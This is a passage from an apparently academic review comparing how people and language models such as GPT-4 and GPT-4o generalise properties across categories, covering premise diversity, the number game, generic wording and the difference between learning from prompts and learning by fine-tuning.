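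| Pattern | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Typicality of the premise | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| More premises help, conclusion about a whole category | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| More premises help, conclusion about one item | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Diversity, conclusion about a whole category | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 | 2 |
| Diversity, conclusion about one item | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 | 0 |
| Premise from another category hurts, conclusion about a whole category | 3 | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 |
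| Premise from another category hurts, conclusion about one item | 2 | 0 | 0 (3 reversed) |

The counts are not quite comparable, because each pattern and type of item had about 220 ratings from people but only 24 answers from GPT-4. The researchers also tried four prompts on GPT-4 and reported results from the best one, in which they told the model it was an expert and asked it to write down its reasoning before choosing.

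The last row shows the clearest difference between GPT-4 and people. People judged a conclusion about a particular bird to be weaker after learning about an animal from another category, while GPT-4 judged it to be stronger. In one example, GPT-4 judged bees more likely to have a property if both flies and orangutans have it than if only flies do. The readout-only network gives the same answer when orangutans are about equally similar to flies and bees.

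Han and colleagues suggest that people assume someone chose the premises to be helpful. A helpful person arguing that bees have a property would have no reason to mention orangutans, so mentioning them suggests that the property isn't specific to insects. On this explanation, GPT-4 failed because its answers didn't take into account why those premises were chosen.

GPT-4's preference may be reasonable. If each premise is simply a true report about an animal, a property shared by flies and orangutans may well be more widespread than one known only in flies. In the arguments about birds, GPT-4 also avoided the clear human error of rating an inference from one bird to all birds as stronger than an inference from the same bird to a single unusual bird.

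In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from a set of 1,168. For conclusions about one item, GPT-4's ratings matched people's almost as well as those of the similarity-coverage model, when that model used human similarity ratings. The similarity-coverage model did better for mammals and birds, and GPT-4 did better for vehicles. For conclusions about all mammals from a single premise, GPT-4's ratings were unrelated to people's, and GPT-3.5 did better. The team tentatively suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-4 less likely to generalise broadly from little evidence. In support of this, another version of GPT-3.5 with such training responded in almost a quarter of these cases that the answer was hard to determine or that it was neutral.

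The team also tried a few arguments in which the kind of property matters. In all four cases where people's judgements go against overall similarity, GPT-4 followed similarity. For example, it rated German shepherds as more likely to bite through wire if Dobermans could than if poodles could. But when the property was unspecified, its answers did reflect causes. It extended a property more readily from carrots to rabbits than from rabbits to carrots, because rabbits eat carrots. Each result was a single answer to one question, and Han and colleagues call this evidence little more than anecdotal.

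All of these results are now dated. The version of GPT-4 is from March 2023, and current models that reason at length may handle the orangutan example differently. Their training text may also describe the experiments. GPT-4's probably included discussions of Osherson and colleagues' paper, although most of the 792 pairs were new. Han's team released its arguments and human judgements, so others can repeat the comparison, preferably adding pairs that could not have been in the models' training text.

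### Suspicious coincidences

The three green peppers are a "suspicious coincidence" because they would be an unlikely sample of all peppers. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a game that measures the same effect with numbers.

In the number game, a program produces some numbers from 1 to 100, such as 2, 16 and 4, and the player judges whether it would also produce others. Seven numbers in the range are powers of two and 50 are even. Under the size principle, one of these examples multiplies the odds of "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/7, or about seven, and all three multiply the odds by (50/7)³, or about 364.

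The researchers used 146 sets of one to four numbers and existing judgements from 606 people. They added a version with cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille could be examples of European cities or of northern-hemisphere cities. For each set, they compared a model's answers with every category that fitted the examples. If a model follows the size principle, its answers should match the smallest of these categories more closely as the number of examples grows.

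With a plain prompt, most models did not extend properties as people do, and they scored about as well as answering at random or always answering "Yes". GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. Llama-3-8B answered "Yes" for 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people.

GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.98 when asked directly about the properties of individual numbers, such as whether 2 is even, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its weak result. Two other prompts made it increasingly favour the smallest category as examples were added. One gave worked examples in which the answer named the property behind it, and the other listed the properties of every number involved. With the listed properties, GPT-4o behaved almost exactly like people. Results for the smaller models were mixed.

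Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the models need explicit access to the possible categories. But listing the properties also allows a simpler strategy of accepting a number only if it has every property that the examples share. After the single example 16, this rule accepts only 16, because no other number in the range is a power of four that ends in 6. Its agreement with powers of four, the smallest category that fits, is 0.40 on the F1 measure. The examples 16, 32 and 2 share only the properties of being even and being a power of two, so the rule accepts 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Its agreement with powers of two is then 0.92.

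Agreement can therefore rise with more examples even if a model makes no assumption about how someone chose them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding examples that rule out no further property. The size principle predicts that a model will still become more confident in the smaller category, while the simpler rule predicts no change.

### "All bears", "bears" and "some bears"

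The wording of a premise also affects how far people extend a property. In a 2002 experiment by Gelman and colleagues, four-year-olds and adults were most willing to say that a particular bear had a property after hearing that all bears had it, less willing after hearing that "bears" had it, and least willing after hearing that some bears did. Linguists call a statement about "bears" in general a generic. Generics allow exceptions, so "dogs are friendly" can be true even if some dogs are not.

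Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that process both images and text. They first gave ten models two tests, so that any later failure would be one of induction and not of vision or basic grammar. The models had to recognise objects in several photographs, and to answer questions about whether all or some of a group of objects had a property. Several models answered "No" too often when every object had the property. Only two, Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion weights, did well enough on both tests.

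The main experiment combined 50 animate and 50 inanimate categories with ten made-up properties and four wordings of the prompt. There were 60,000 questions about an object in a photograph and 12,000 without images, about something such as "my bear". In both models, the average probability of "Yes" was highest after "all", lower after the generic and lowest after "some". Generics also had less effect for inanimate things, which fits how people use generics, mostly about animals.

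The models could have learned a separate response to each word, so the team examined the models' hidden representations of other phrases with the same meanings. In the middle layers of the larger model, "every bear" lay close to "all bears", "certain bears" to "some bears", and "a bear is daxable" to the generic statement. This suggests that the model groups the statements by meaning, but the researchers did not test whether changing the representations would change its answers.

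The experiment tests property inheritance from a category to one of its members, so it doesn't show whether wording affects the spread from robins to sparrows. A fine-tuned model might learn "some robins can dax" mainly as an association between robins and daxing, and extend it to sparrows as strongly as it would extend "all robins can dax". Researchers could check this by training one copy of a model on each sentence until both copies gave their training sentences the same probability, then testing both copies on a particular robin and on sparrows.

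### Premises in the prompt and in the weights

All these comparisons with people are limited as evidence about fine-tuning because they put the premises in the prompt. The model can then read the premises together, compare them with the question and sometimes write out its reasoning, whereas a fine-tuned model has to answer without the premises in its prompt.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on a set of documents or putting the same documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because long prompts made the model less accurate.

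The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was largest for reversed facts. The model was given one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities that began with the name, and then had to pick the name that fitted a description. It was almost always right when the training documents were in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it almost always chose wrongly, picking other names that had followed descriptions in the training data. For 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

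The most relevant experiment used a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. To test property inheritance, a model might be given the facts that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), then tested on whether it infers that gruds are rony. Putting the facts in the prompt again gave better results than fine-tuning, both on these inferences and on reversals. But fine-tuning produced some correct reversals here. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts in the training data gave the model another way to connect the two terms.

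When the only fact about a category was its parent category, putting the documents in the prompt helped very little. The advantage of prompts also depends on the model. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests, including the inheritance questions, with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

The right answers in these tests all follow from the training facts, so the tests don't measure how far a model extends a property when those facts don't settle the answer. They show that a model's success with premises in its prompt is poor evidence of what it will do after training on them. The human patterns that depend on comparing premises, such as caution about extending a property after seeing it in three green peppers, seem least likely to appear in networks. The effect of similarity seems more likely to, because it can arise from overlap between hidden representations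 without any comparison.

A fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning may be an intermediate case. When asked whether sparrows can dax, the model might first write that robins can, and then reason from that sentence as it would from one in a prompt. An experiment that scores only the probability of "true" would not detect this. Researchers could ask the same fine-tuned model for an immediate answer and for one after reasoning, and compare how far the property spreads.

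Lampinen and colleagues also greatly improved the results of fine-tuning by having a language model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt, then adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, fine-tuning then gave better results than learning from the prompt. The method suits conclusions that must be true, but it would be riskier for property induction, because adding "sparrows can dax" to the training data would teach a guess as fact.

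### Which human findings have researchers tested by fine-tuning?

The experiments by Misra and colleagues come closest to repeating the human studies with fine-tuning. The table compares what those experiments covered with the results from prompts.

| Human finding | Premises in the prompt | Premises learned by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar items receive the property more | GPT-4 agreed with people | Spread was greater for more similar animals |
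| More premises from one category help | GPT-4 agreed with people | Scores rose, but also for animals outside the category |
| Typical premises are stronger | GPT-4 agreed with people | Not tested |
| Diverse premises are stronger | GPT-4 showed this for whole categories, but the people in the same study did not | Not tested |
| A premise from another category can hurt | GPT-4 showed the reverse for conclusions about one item | Not tested |
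| Several narrow examples limit the conclusion | Weak or absent with a plain prompt | Not tested |
| The kind of property matters | GPT-4 followed overall similarity in four anecdotal cases | Not tested |
| "All", generic and "some" differ | Two models agreed with people | Not tested |

In Sobotka and colleagues' work with invented items, a new property spread more to the item that shared most properties with the trained one, which adds to the evidence on similarity. But they always taught the new property on a single item, so their results don't address the findings that involve several premises.

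Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. Misra and colleagues used 240 sets of two to five animals from the same category. If the scores for individual sets are still available, a new analysis could compare diverse sets with narrow ones, controlling for how similar each set was to the target animals. The 60 sets with a single animal could provide a first test of typicality. Such an analysis should also account for how much training each set needed, because training to a fixed standard can reverse the typicality effect.

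Testing the effect of adding a premise from another category needs a new experiment, and the calculation for the simple network provides a clear standard for judging the results. Researchers could measure the output gradients for flies, bees and orangutans before training, and use them to predict whether adding orangutans should raise or lower the answer for bees. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on flies alone and another on flies and orangutans. If the answer for bees fell when the gradients predicted a rise, fixed similarities could not explain the result. The model might have taken the choice of premises into account, as people seem to, or training on orangutans might have changed its representations.
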